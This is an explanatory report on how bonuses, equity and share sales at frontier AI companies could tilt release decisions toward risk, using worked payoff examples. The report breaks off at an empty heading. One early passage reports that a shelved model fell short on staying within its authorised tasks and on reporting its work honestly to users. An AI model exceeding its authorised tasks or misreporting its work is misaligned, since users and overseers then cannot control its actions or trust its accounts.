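# Designing pay at frontier AI companies to discourage risky release decisions

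## How can pay influence a decision to release an AI model?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Their staff receive a salary, usually some company shares, and sometimes a bonus, so their earnings can depend on whether and when a model is released to customers. Releasing a model can also put the public at risk, because thieves can use the same model that helps a bank's engineers find security flaws. Many of the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release have a financial interest in the answer, and the terms of their pay affect how strong that interest is and whether it favors release.

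### Release decisions and the people who shape them

A release decision is the choice to make a model available, delay it, restrict it or cancel it. OpenAI took each of these courses within two months of 2026. In August it announced that early tests of a model named Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. It would expand testing and slow development before any release, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). By 1 September, further tests had confirmed the Critical rating, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). The company judged its new safeguards sufficient and planned to release the model, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. At the end of September it dropped the planned October launch of a successor,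 GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on "a trade-off" in safety work. Jain said the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on how it reported its work to users.

Several groups influence a release decision. Product and research teams build the model, propose a launch date and make most of the small choices that determine what the model can do by then. Risk evaluators test it for dangerous abilities and report the results. At OpenAI, those results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders that recommends whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The panel cannot block a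 release by withholding its advice, and the chief executive or delegate appoints its members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, so some of these rules may have changed.

Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if the case for going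 ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Pay can therefore influence a release decision at more than one level of the company. A scheme that covered only the chief executive would miss the evaluator who decides when to stop testing, even though most of what the chief executive knows about the danger may come from that evaluator's report.

### What safety frameworks settle and what they leave open

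METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) calls documents of this type frontier safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, nine of which had set conditions for halting a deployment. Usually, the company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the company must hold it back until adequate safeguards are in place.

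Release decisions still involve a good deal of judgement, starting with how thoroughly to test the model. A model may show more ability when evaluators give it better tools or spend longer drawing the ability out, so OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its process starts with automated tests. If the scores stay below thresholds set in advance, the advisory panel may stop there or ask for a "deep dive", which can mean bringing in outside specialists or running laboratory studies. These take time, and someone at the company usually has a target to meet the launch date.

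Someone then has to interpret the results. Evaluations often measure a stand-in for the danger, since nobody can test directly whether a model would help to start an epidemic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The company has at times treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule this out. It took this cautious approach with Astra in August, but a panel under more pressure could have called the same preliminary scores inconclusive.

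Whether to wait is the hardest of these judgements to reduce to a rule. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without giving a number. It may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Pay has little influence when a clear rule dictates the outcome, but it has more on decisions like these, where two competent people could defend opposite answers.

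### The parts of a pay package

Most pay packages combine cash with equity, which means company shares or rights to shares. The examples below follow an imaginary engineer at a company whose shares are worth $100 each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Fixed cash pay for doing the job | The engineer receives $20,000 a month whether or not a model comes out |
| Bonus | Extra pay that depends on a result or on a manager's assessment | A good annual review brings $30,000 |
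| Launch bonus | A payment the company makes because it releases a model or feature | The next model's release brings $50,000 |
| Restricted stock unit (RSU) | A promise of a share, which the company delivers once stated conditions hold | 4,000 RSUs turn into 4,000 shares, worth $400,000 |
| Stock option | A right to buy a share at a fixed price, worth using only if the share price rises above it | An option to buy at $100 yields $40 if the price reaches $140, and nothing if it falls to $60 |
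| Vesting | The process by which promised equity becomes the employee's own, usually through continued employment | 1,000 of the 4,000 RSUs vest each year; leaving after two years forfeits 2,000 |
| Trigger | The condition that must hold before the company pays a bonus or equity vests | "The model is available to customers by 30 June" |
| Performance window | The period over which results count towards a trigger | 1 January to 30 June |
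| Deferral | Holding back pay already awarded until a later date | The company awards the $50,000 in June, pays half at once and keeps the rest for two years |
| Malus | Cancelling deferred pay before paying it out | The company learns that the engineer hid a failed test and cancels the second $25,000 |
| Clawback | Taking back pay after paying it out | The engineer also has to return the first $25,000 |

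The details of these terms can matter as much as their presence. Equity may vest in instalments or all on one day. *The Risk of Rewards* (2021), a guide to executive pay from FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investment, advises companies to avoid large one-off payouts and spread the reward over time. FCLTGlobal lists restated accounts, ethical misconduct and breach of a non-compete clause as grounds for clawback, none of which would cover a release that did great damage after an honest misjudgement.

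### Two gaps that pay might close

When one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has different interests, and the principal cannot fully observe the agent's work, economists call this a principal-agent problem. Companies contain a chain of these relationships, in which shareholders rely on the board, the board on the chief executive, and the chief executive on evaluators and engineers. An executive reading a test report that shows no problems cannot easily tell whether the evaluator stopped testing because the model was safe or because the launch date was close.

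The standard remedy is to give the agent a share in the principal's gains and losses. FCLTGlobal describes the size of an executive's required shareholding as a measure of how far they are a principal as well as an agent. For AI releases, though, the first question is who the principal should be, because an employee's interests can differ from the company's, and the company's from the public's.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the engineer's company has 400 million shares and is worth $40 billion. Releasing a model now, instead of after three more months of testing, would earn it an extra $400 million, or $1 a share. Releasing now also carries a probability *p* of an accident that the extra testing would prevent. The accident would do $200 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $20 billion, or $50 a share, through compensation and lost business. Anyone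 who gains *B* from an early release and loses *L* in an accident does better to wait when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/*L*.

| Whose interest | Gain from early release (*B*) | Loss in an accident (*L*) | Better to wait when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, including the company | $400 million | $200 billion | 0.2% |
| Company | $400 million | $20 billion | 2% |
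| Engineer with 4,000 shares | $4,000 | $200,000 | 2% |
| Same engineer, with a $50,000 launch bonus that a delay would forfeit | $54,000 | $200,000 | 27% |
| Engineer with the launch bonus and no shares | $50,000 | nothing | never |

If the engineer were paid only in shares, their incentives would match the company's exactly. The $50,000 launch bonus breaks this match because it is much larger than the $4,000 that an early release adds to the value of the engineer's shares. The board could completely close the gap between the engineer's incentives and the company's by abolishing the bonus. But at any accident risk between 0.2% and 2%, both would still favor releasing a model that the public would be better off waiting for. Aligning their incentives may even make the outcome worse for the public in that range, since an employee with no stake in the share price might be more willing to object.

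The arithmetic omits some of the benefits and harms of release. Customers also gain from earlier access, as do security teams that would use the model for defence, which raises the level of risk at which the public should prefer delay. But shareholders would bear only part of the worst losses. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Losses on that scale can exceed everything a company owns, and its share price cannot fall below zero. This limit on shareholders' losses is one source of what economists call convex pay, which rewards risk.

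A company can also try to narrow the second gap by means other than pay. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This legal duty applies to directors and has no direct effect on the engineer, whose shares may still lose value in the week after a delay.

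### Three channels

In the most familiar case, pay changes a manager's choice. The manager understands that another month of testing would be prudent, but argues for release because the performance window for a launch bonus closes in two weeks. Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that people do respond to such dates. FCLTGlobal cites research in which companies cut investment in the quarters when executives' equity was due to vest, and chief executives released more discretionary news in the months when their own equity vested. Timing an announcement is a much smaller matter than releasing a dangerous model, so these findings are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

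Pay can also bias a person's judgement of the evidence, even if they never consciously put money first. For example, an evaluator with a large shareholding might find the reassuring explanation of an ambiguous score a little more convincing. To avoid conflicts of interest in external reviews of its Risk Reports, Anthropic requires that the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in its reporting chain have no financial interest in Anthropic. It sets no matching condition for the internal experts who draft the reports.

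This effect is harder to counter with penalties. The threat of clawback gives a manager who knows the risk a reason to hold back, but one who sincerely believes the model is safe does not expect to repay anything, so the threat will have much less influence.

The third channel is selection, which works before any particular release comes up. An offer made up mostly of stock options appeals most to applicants who expect the company to grow fast, who may also be the least inclined to slow it down. Vesting then affects who stays. The engineer who leaves after two years gives up $200,000 of unvested shares. The prospect of that loss may keep a worried employee at the company, but it may also discourage them from raising concerns. FCLTGlobal warns that a company that relies mainly on pay to attract and keep an executive has probably hired the wrong person. Its guide is about chief executives,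 but the point seems at least as strong for a safety team.

### Money among other motives

Few people at these companies work only for money, and some of their other motives can also lead them to favour release. One is belief in the company's mission. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. An employee who accepts this may want to release quickly without considering the share price. Loyalty to colleagues who have worked on a launch for months also encourages release. The desire for status can encourage either release or caution, depending on whether a team admires the person who ships first or the one who finds the flaw.

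Money and status are also hard to separate. In a PwC survey cited in FCLTGlobal's guide, executives cared more about earning more than their peers than about the absolute amount, which suggests that a bonus may work partly as a signal of rank. A modest launch bonus could therefore matter more than its cash value if staff saw it as a sign of what the company honours. Paying for caution also carries a risk. The same guide cites research in which badly matched financial rewards crowded out people's own motivation. An evaluator who already reports problems out of conscience might do so less readily once paid for each report.

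## How are staff at frontier AI companies paid today?

Equity makes up most of the known pay packages at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two frontier companies with the most public information about pay. Anthropic had to disclose its top executives' pay terms before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI remains private, so most of the figures on its pay come from documents it gave to investors, which later reached the press.

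### OpenAI and the competition for researchers

In 2025 OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a staff of roughly 4,000. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that the Wall Street Journal found this was 34 times the usual level at 18 other large technology companies before they went public. OpenAI expected stock-based pay to equal 46% of its 2025 revenue, compared with 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook before they went public.

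The average probably overstates what a typical employee receives, because a small number of researchers get the largest packages. Even so, it shows roughly how much a release could be worth to staff. Someone who had kept four average annual awards would own about $6 million of shares if the price had not changed. If a release raised the company's value by 1%, their shares would gain $60,000, more than the $50,000 launch bonus in the earlier example. They would lose the same amount if the company's value fell by 1%.

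Competition for researchers explains part of this spending. In 2025 Meta tried to recruit senior AI researchers with offers that were often worth several hundred million dollars each, and a few reached $1 billion, according to Jacobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million and nobody had yet accepted, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Meta still hired more than 20 OpenAI employees. Jacobs does not report how much of the offers was cash, how much was equity or what recruits had to do to earn it.

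OpenAI responded in August 2025 with one-off awards, a few worth millions, to some research and engineering staff, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The awards were meant to keep people at the company, and neither NDTV Profit nor Jacobs connects them with the release of a model.

OpenAI also ended a rule that made new staff work for six months before any of their equity vested. This makes its offers more attractive to recruits, and it may also help safety. A new employee who objects to how the company tests its models can leave in the fourth month without necessarily losing all the equity they have earned so far.

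More recent figures suggest that equity will remain the main part of OpenAI's pay. In autumn 2025 the company set aside shares worth about $50 billion, or 10% of its value, for future staff awards (Newsmax, *OpenAI Earmarks $50B for Employee Stock Grant*, 2026). Its British subsidiary recorded costs of £258 million for 110 staff in its 2025 accounts, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026). Of this, £87 million was salaries and £168 million was share awards, which are an accounting cost and not cash that staff received (Dagens PS, *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, 2026). The average package a year earlier was less than half as large, according to Infobae.

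Altman received $76,001 in 2024 and holds no OpenAI equity grant, according to Kenh14's *Mức lương của CEO OpenAI thấp hơn nhiều nhân viên*, which traces his wealth to investments in other companies. So the person with the final say over OpenAI's releases has a smaller direct stake in its share price than many of his advisers. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post concerned with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

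### What Anthropic disclosed about its executives

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed the registration statement that US companies file before an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. Financial Express (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million for 2025. This consisted of a $654,167 salary, $9.26 million in RSUs, $4.03 million in stock options and $4.01 million in other benefits, mostly personal security. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president, received the same salary and equity. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received $720,250 and no new equity that year, but he already held options from 2024 on 14 million shares. In 2026 the Amodeis' salaries rose to $1.38 million, and all three executives received more options and RSUs.

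The Amodeis' RSUs vest quarterly while they stay at Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit (2026), none could vest until the company's registration statement took effect, which Anthropic counts as a performance condition. This condition rewarded them for taking the company public, and the IPO has now satisfied it. The remaining terms reward them for staying and for raising the share price.

Options can encourage more risk than shares do, because the holder gains if the share price rises but cannot lose more than the option's whole value. Anthropic's older options have mostly lost this effect. The Amodeis' 2025 options let them buy shares at $2.38, and the IPO price was $83. If the share price fell by 10% from $83, an RSU would lose 10% of its value and one of these options would lose 10.3%. An option from February 2026, with an exercise price of $17.66, would lose 12.7%. All three would give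 an executive a similar reason to avoid a fall, whereas a new option to buy at $83 could become worthless.

Financial Express and NDTV Profit both describe the filing's pay terms in detail, and neither reports an award, vesting condition or clawback that depends on safety. Financial Express describes a clawback policy that lets Anthropic recover pay after a financial restatement, which is a correction to accounts a company has already published. A harmful release would not trigger that policy unless the accounts also turned out to be wrong.

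Anthropic could still consider safety when it decides on raises and new awards. Vas Narasimhan chairs the board committee that oversees executive pay, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Outside directors will have an interest in the share price because, from 2027, they will receive $325,000 a year in RSUs on top of $100,000 in cash. The chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, receives a fixed fee.

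The severance terms may make it easier for an executive to resist pressure to release a model. If Anthropic dismisses one of the Amodeis without cause, or one of them resigns for "good reason", the company owes 24 months of salary and lets another 12 months of time-based equity vest. Rao would receive 12 months of salary and the same extra vesting. An executive who resigned in protest at a release would qualify only if the contracts' definition of "good reason" covered it.

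### The founders' shares and pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold nearly equal stakes, of between 231 million and 244 million shares each (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). This removes one possible reason for a founder to push for a launch, since a launch wouldn't earn any founder much more than the others.

The founders' stakes are so large that their annual pay hardly affects their wealth. Each stake was worth around $20 billion at the IPO price, and a $1 change in the share price changes its value by about $240 million, more than 170 times a founder's yearly salary. Even if the board made all of Dario Amodei's salary depend on safety, the financial effect on him would be small compared with that of an ordinary day's trading.

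Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. A founder who keeps the pledge will retain a fifth of any gain, or about $4 billion at the IPO price. The pledge also does little to reduce a founder's desire for a high share price, because a higher price means more money for causes the founder cares about.

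According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees who pledge shares to charity can keep some influence because they receive votes on certain matters, roughly in proportion to the number of shares pledged. These votes come through a special class of share that carries no right to money.

### SpaceX, Google and Microsoft

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the AI developer xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Before its IPO in June 2026, SpaceX granted Musk two awards totalling 1.3 billion restricted shares. Both require the company to reach set market values. Gerut reports that one also requires a human colony on Mars and the other requires data centres in space. According to Mint (2026), the Mars award requires a market value of $7.5 trillion and a colony of a million people. Musk's pay as chief executive in 2025 was $54,080.

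These awards depend on growth and completed projects, and none of the reported milestones concerns the safety of xAI's models. An accident at xAI would cost Musk part of an award only if it kept SpaceX from reaching a milestone. A release that moved SpaceX closer to a target market value would help him earn an award, even if its harms appeared later.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, discloses the pay of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mint puts his 2025 package at $10.9 million, including $8.8 million for his personal security. A second measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested shares, puts it at $213.9 million. The usual pay figure can therefore leave out most of what an executive gains when the share price rises. Neither figure shows how Google DeepMind pays the people who build and test its models. Microsoft ties part of its senior executives' pay to security, which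 overlaps only partly with the safety of model releases.

A single model is also likely to affect the share prices of Google, Microsoft and Meta less than Anthropic's, because those three companies have large businesses that do not depend on selling access to models. An evaluator at Google DeepMind with $1 million of Alphabet shares would probably gain less from a successful release than an Anthropic evaluator with $1 million of Anthropic shares.

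### Turning shares into cash

A vested share in a private company may be worth a lot on paper, but its owner usually cannot sell it freely. Staff may even owe tax on their shares before they can sell any (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). Companies therefore arrange sales in which the company or outside investors buy shares from eligible staff at a set price.

The company decides who can sell shares and how many. Anthropic's 2025 buyback let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, worth at most $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. For a larger sale in early 2026, Anthropic reduced the service requirement to 12 months, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. OpenAI had held at least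 eight sales in five years by June 2026, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, according to Wilson. It spent another $7 billion buying shares from staff in August, according to Rahmoune (2026) in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*.

The date of a sale can matter as much as the vesting date, because vested shares can still gain or lose value until the employee sells them. After the sale, the employee holds cash, and harm discovered later cannot reduce it unless a clawback applies.

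Anthropic's share price shows how much the date can change the payout. The figures below come from IBTimes UK, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) CFO Krishna Rao Sells 830,000 Shares of Company Stock*.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Value of 1,000 shares before tax |
|---|---|---|
| April, company-arranged sale | $25.91 | $25,910 |
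| 19 November, IPO price | $83.00 | $83,000 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $111,500 |
| 20 November, close | $88.65 | $88,650 |
| 27 November, average price of Rao's sale | $90.60 | $90,600 |
| 1 December, during trading | $110.76 | $110,760 |

Rao sold 830,000 shares on 27 November for $75.2 million. Two trading days later, they would have sold for about $16.7 million more, which is more than 13 years of his current salary.

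An IPO also lets a release affect staff pay sooner. In a company-arranged sale, the share price usually follows the latest investment round and may stay the same for months. Once the shares trade publicly, a launch or a delay can move the price within minutes. Anthropic's price may be especially volatile for now, because only about 6% of the company trades freely, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026).

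Most existing Anthropic shareholders cannot sell all their shares at once. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports sale restrictions of up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders and other large holders. The Amodeis each sold about $280 million of shares in the IPO. For Dario Amodei, this was about 1.4% of his holding, so most of his wealth will still depend on how Anthropic's models perform over the coming year.

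Other employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its annual results in early 2027. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance. They can set up a plan only during five days around the quarterly results. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 days for many employees.

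Preset stock sale plans are unusual for ordinary staff. Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* noted in July, when Anthropic was still considering the idea, that most listed companies let ordinary staff sell during set periods after each quarter's results. The main aim of preset plans is to prevent insider trading. Under such a plan, an engineer who learns that a model has failed a safety test cannot rush to sell before the public finds out.

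Employees with these plans still care about the share price on the day of the sale. An engineer with a sale fixed for 15 March knows months ahead that a successful launch on 10 March could raise the payout, and that a delay announced the same week could reduce it. If the model's flaws come to light in June, the engineer will already have the cash from the March sale. A 60-day wait makes it harder to profit from secret information, but it is too short to make staff lose money from harm that takes a year to appear.

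### What a delay would do to pay

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards, before approving a launch, ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including its effect on compensation. The disclosed terms allow a rough version of this test.

| Part of pay | What it rewards | Effect of a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Doing the job | None |
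| RSUs that vest every quarter | Staying, and a higher share price | The next instalment vests on time but may be worth less |
| Older options at a very low price | Almost the same as RSUs | Almost the same as RSUs |
| Shares with a fixed sale date | A high price on that date | A smaller payout if the price is still down when the sale takes place |
| An Anthropic founder's existing shares | Growth in the company's value | A loss on paper of about $240 million for each $1 fall in the price |
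| A launch bonus, if there is one | Release within the performance window | Loss of the whole bonus if the window closes first |

None of the pay terms that Anthropic is known to have disclosed directly penalises staff for a delay. The pressure comes through the share price, which depends on how investors react. They might sell if a delay threatens revenue, or they might take it as a sign that the company has avoided a costly accident. Staff who expect investors to sell have a financial reason to oppose a delay, even though their RSUs keep vesting.

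### What is not known about ordinary staff

Anthropic's filing gives individual pay figures for only three executives and mainly totals for everyone else. On 30 June 2026, the shares covered by Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to buy them by exercising the options, according to IBTimes UK, and slightly over half of that value was in options that had already vested. The average exercise price was $2.89, so most of these options now behave much like shares.

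IBTimes UK notes that these totals do not show how the equity is divided among staff. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026. People who joined early, when the shares were cheap, probably hold much of the option value, so two evaluators doing the same job could have very different amounts at stake in a release. OpenAI discloses even less, and its hiring materials do not set out one standard award for all staff, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*.

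Very little information is available about ordinary bonuses. The reported breakdown of OpenAI's British accounts separates salaries from share awards but gives no figure for bonuses. The August 2025 awards show that OpenAI sometimes makes special payments, but not whether it pays a regular annual bonus or what staff must do to receive one. Promotions and yearly reviews could also influence release decisions. If managers give better ratings to teams that release on time, a review can work like a launch bonus even when no contract mentions a release.

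It is also unknown whether any frontier company pays launch bonuses in the strict sense. Jacobs, NDTV Profit and Financial Express describe none, but they covered equity and executive pay, so the omission is only weak evidence that none exist. To settle the question, a company would have to publish what triggers bonuses for the staff who build, test and approve its models.

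## When does a bonus or a shareholding make a risky release attractive?

Pay makes a risky release attractive when the person who receives it gains more from a good outcome than they lose from a bad one. Such pay is called convex because a graph of pay against results curves upwards. A share is not convex, because its owner gains a dollar when the price rises by a dollar and loses a dollar when it falls by a dollar. A gamble with equal chances of either leaves the owner no better or worse off on average. With bonuses and stock options, the gain and the loss are usually unequal.

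### Thresholds, options and limited losses

Suppose an AI company promises a manager $50,000 if a new model earns at least $100 million in its first quarter. The manager could release the model with strict limits on its use, and knows roughly how much it would earn that way. Releasing it with few limits is equally likely to earn $30 million more or $30 million less, so the company earns the same on average either way.

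| Earnings with strict limits | Earnings with few limits | Expected bonus with strict limits | Expected bonus with few limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $90 million or $30 million | nothing | nothing |
| $95 million | $125 million or $65 million | nothing | $25,000 |
| $105 million | $135 million or $75 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $150 million | $180 million or $120 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |

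If the cautious release would earn $95 million, the manager has nothing to lose from the gamble, because the bonus would be missed anyway. At $105 million the bonus is already safe, and gambling can only endanger it. The manager at $95 million would even accept a gamble that is bad for the company. A release with equal chances of earning $115 million and $35 million brings in $20 million less on average than a certain $95 million, but it raises the expected bonus from nothing to $25,000.

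A manager with no hope of earning the bonus may respond differently. *Managing Option Fragility* (Hall and Knox, 2002) cites evidence that executives who expect to miss this year's target push profits into the next year to improve their chances then. How the company measures results within the performance window also matters a great deal, because an averaged trigger or a knock-out condition changes how much a manager can gain from a late gamble.

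A stock option works like a threshold bonus with no upper limit. If the share price is $100 and a risky release would move it to $140 or $60 with equal probability, a share is worth $100 on average whether or not the release goes ahead. An option to buy at $100 would yield nothing if exercised today, but after the release it would yield either $40 or nothing, an average of $20. The option is worth more when the range of possible prices is wider. Choe (2001) concludes in *Leverage, Volatility and Executive Stock Options* that a company whose risky projects have more volatile returns should grant its managers fewer options, or they will choose those projects too often.

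Even pay without a threshold or an option has a floor, because an employee cannot lose more than the pay at stake. A manager with a $50,000 bonus at stake loses the same amount whether an accident costs the company $1 million or $10 billion. Companies sometimes raise this floor after a bad year. Hall and Knox studied the top five executives at large and medium-sized American companies in the 1990s. They found that when a falling share price weakened executives' incentives, bigger option grants the following year restored about 40% of the lost incentives. They point out that this rewards poor performance. An executive who expects such a grant has less to fear from a release that goes wrong.

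### Why some option holders become cautious

When the share price is far above an option's exercise price, as with Anthropic's older options, the option behaves much like a share and can even make its holder avoid risk. *Executive Stock Options* (Brisley, 2004) models a risk-averse manager who can play safe or take a project that is profitable on average, with equal chances of a large gain, a small gain and a large loss. Suppose the share price is $100 and the project would move it to $142, $102 or $62.

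With an exercise price of $100, the manager's option is worth nothing if they play safe and $14.67 on average if they take the project. With an exercise price of $10, it is worth a certain $90 if they play safe and $92 on average if they take the project, with a one-in-three chance of only $52. A manager with no other savings and a moderate dislike of risk (logarithmic utility) would value the second gamble at about $86 and turn it down. Brisley treats this as a problem for shareholders, who want the manager to accept profitable risks, and suggests letting more options vest as the share price rises so that the manager can cash them in.

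Many of Anthropic's staff are in a similar position, with options on shares now worth far more than the exercise price and probably most of their wealth in the company. People in that position want to protect what they have. In *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, Hall and Murphy calculated that an executive with half their wealth in company shares would value a new ten-year option at 63.5% of what it costs the company to grant. A more risk-averse executive with two-thirds of their wealth in shares would value it at only 21%.

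Employees who already hold shares want to protect the share price, but a release that does so may still endanger the public. If investors expect a launch in March, releasing on time may be the cautious choice for a shareholder, because a delay would make the price fall. A recruit who joins after the IPO and receives options at the current price has a different incentive, because options gain value if the price rises but don't expose their holder to the same loss if it falls. Two evaluators working on the same model could therefore have opposite financial attitudes to risk because one joined two years earlier.

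The effect of options is harder to predict when the share price is far below the exercise price. Brisley notes that the holder may gamble to restore the options' value or may stop caring about them. *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) models a risk-averse manager paid with an option on the assets they manage. In the model, the manager takes ever greater risks as the assets' value approaches zero, but takes less risk when granted more options. The danger of a gamble is probably greatest at a company that has fallen behind its rivals, where staff may feel that only a spectacular release can make their options valuable again.

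Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that new options increase risk-taking overall. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, used the fixed schedules of multi-year pay plans to separate the effect of options from the reasons a board might have for granting them. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the share price by 2.8% to 4.2%. Most of this came from extra borrowing, which is a very different risk from releasing a product with too little testing.

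Product recalls are a closer comparison. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found that companies that paid a larger share of the chief executive's compensation in options were more likely to recall a product later, and recalled products more often. The link was weaker under founders and long-serving chief executives. According to the abstract, the US Food and Drug Administration regulates the companies studied, so their products had to meet safety rules, as frontier models now do in some places. The study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Shue and Townsend's, because a board that wants fast growth might choose both generous options and a hurried product schedule.

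### A $200,000 bonus with a deadline

An example shows how much the terms of a bonus can matter. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can release a model now, with a 2% chance of a serious incident, or test it for three more months, which would cut the chance to 0.5%. An incident would cost the company $1 billion and the rest of society $5 billion. The delay would cost the company $10 million.

The extra testing reduces the chance of an incident by 1.5 percentage points. This saves the company an expected $15 million, so it should accept the $10 million cost of waiting. The rest of society saves an expected $75 million. The manager in charge of the release has a $200,000 launch bonus, which the company claws back in full after any incident, and also owns $5 million of the company's shares.

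| Interest | Expected result of releasing now | Expected result of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Loss of $20 million | Loss of $15 million | Waiting, by $5 million |
| The rest of society | Loss of $100 million | Loss of $25 million | Waiting, by $75 million |
| Bonus payable only if the release meets the deadline | Gain of $196,000 | Nothing | Releasing now, by $196,000 |
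| Bonus payable whenever the model ships | Gain of $196,000 | Gain of $199,000 | Waiting, by $3,000 |
| $5 million of shares | Loss of $200 | Loss of $150 | Waiting, by $50 |

With a deadline, even perfect clawback hardly helps. It applies in only 2% of cases, so it takes just $4,000 off the expected value of the bonus, while missing the deadline takes off everything. Without the deadline, the same clawback makes waiting slightly better for the manager. (Real clawback is far from perfect, as the experience of banks shows.)

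The company could keep the deadline and try to outweigh it by replacing clawback with a fine for any incident, whether the release was early or late. Waiting reduces the manager's chance of paying the fine by 1.5 percentage points, so to outweigh the $200,000 bonus, the fine would have to be at least $200,000 divided by 0.015, or about $13.3 million, which is 67 times the bonus. Few employees anywhere could pay that, though some at Anthropic could. Before the IPO, Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. But it is hard to imagine even them signing a contract that put $13.3 million of their own money at risk for a $200,000 bonus.

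Removing the deadline is much cheaper, but small changes could erase the $3,000 advantage of waiting. If the company paid even 2% less for a late release, the manager would again do better to release now. A manager would also release now if they preferred $196,000 today to $199,000 in three months, which amounts to an interest rate of about 6% a year, or if they expected to leave the company before the later date and lose the bonus.

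A bonus payable whenever the model ships also does nothing to encourage the manager to cancel it. Suppose the extra tests show a 30% chance of an incident that no further work can reduce. Releasing the model is still worth $140,000 to the manager, and abandoning it is worth nothing. To remove this pressure too, the company would have to pay for the quality of the work and the testing whether or not it released the model.

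### How much a shareholding pulls towards caution

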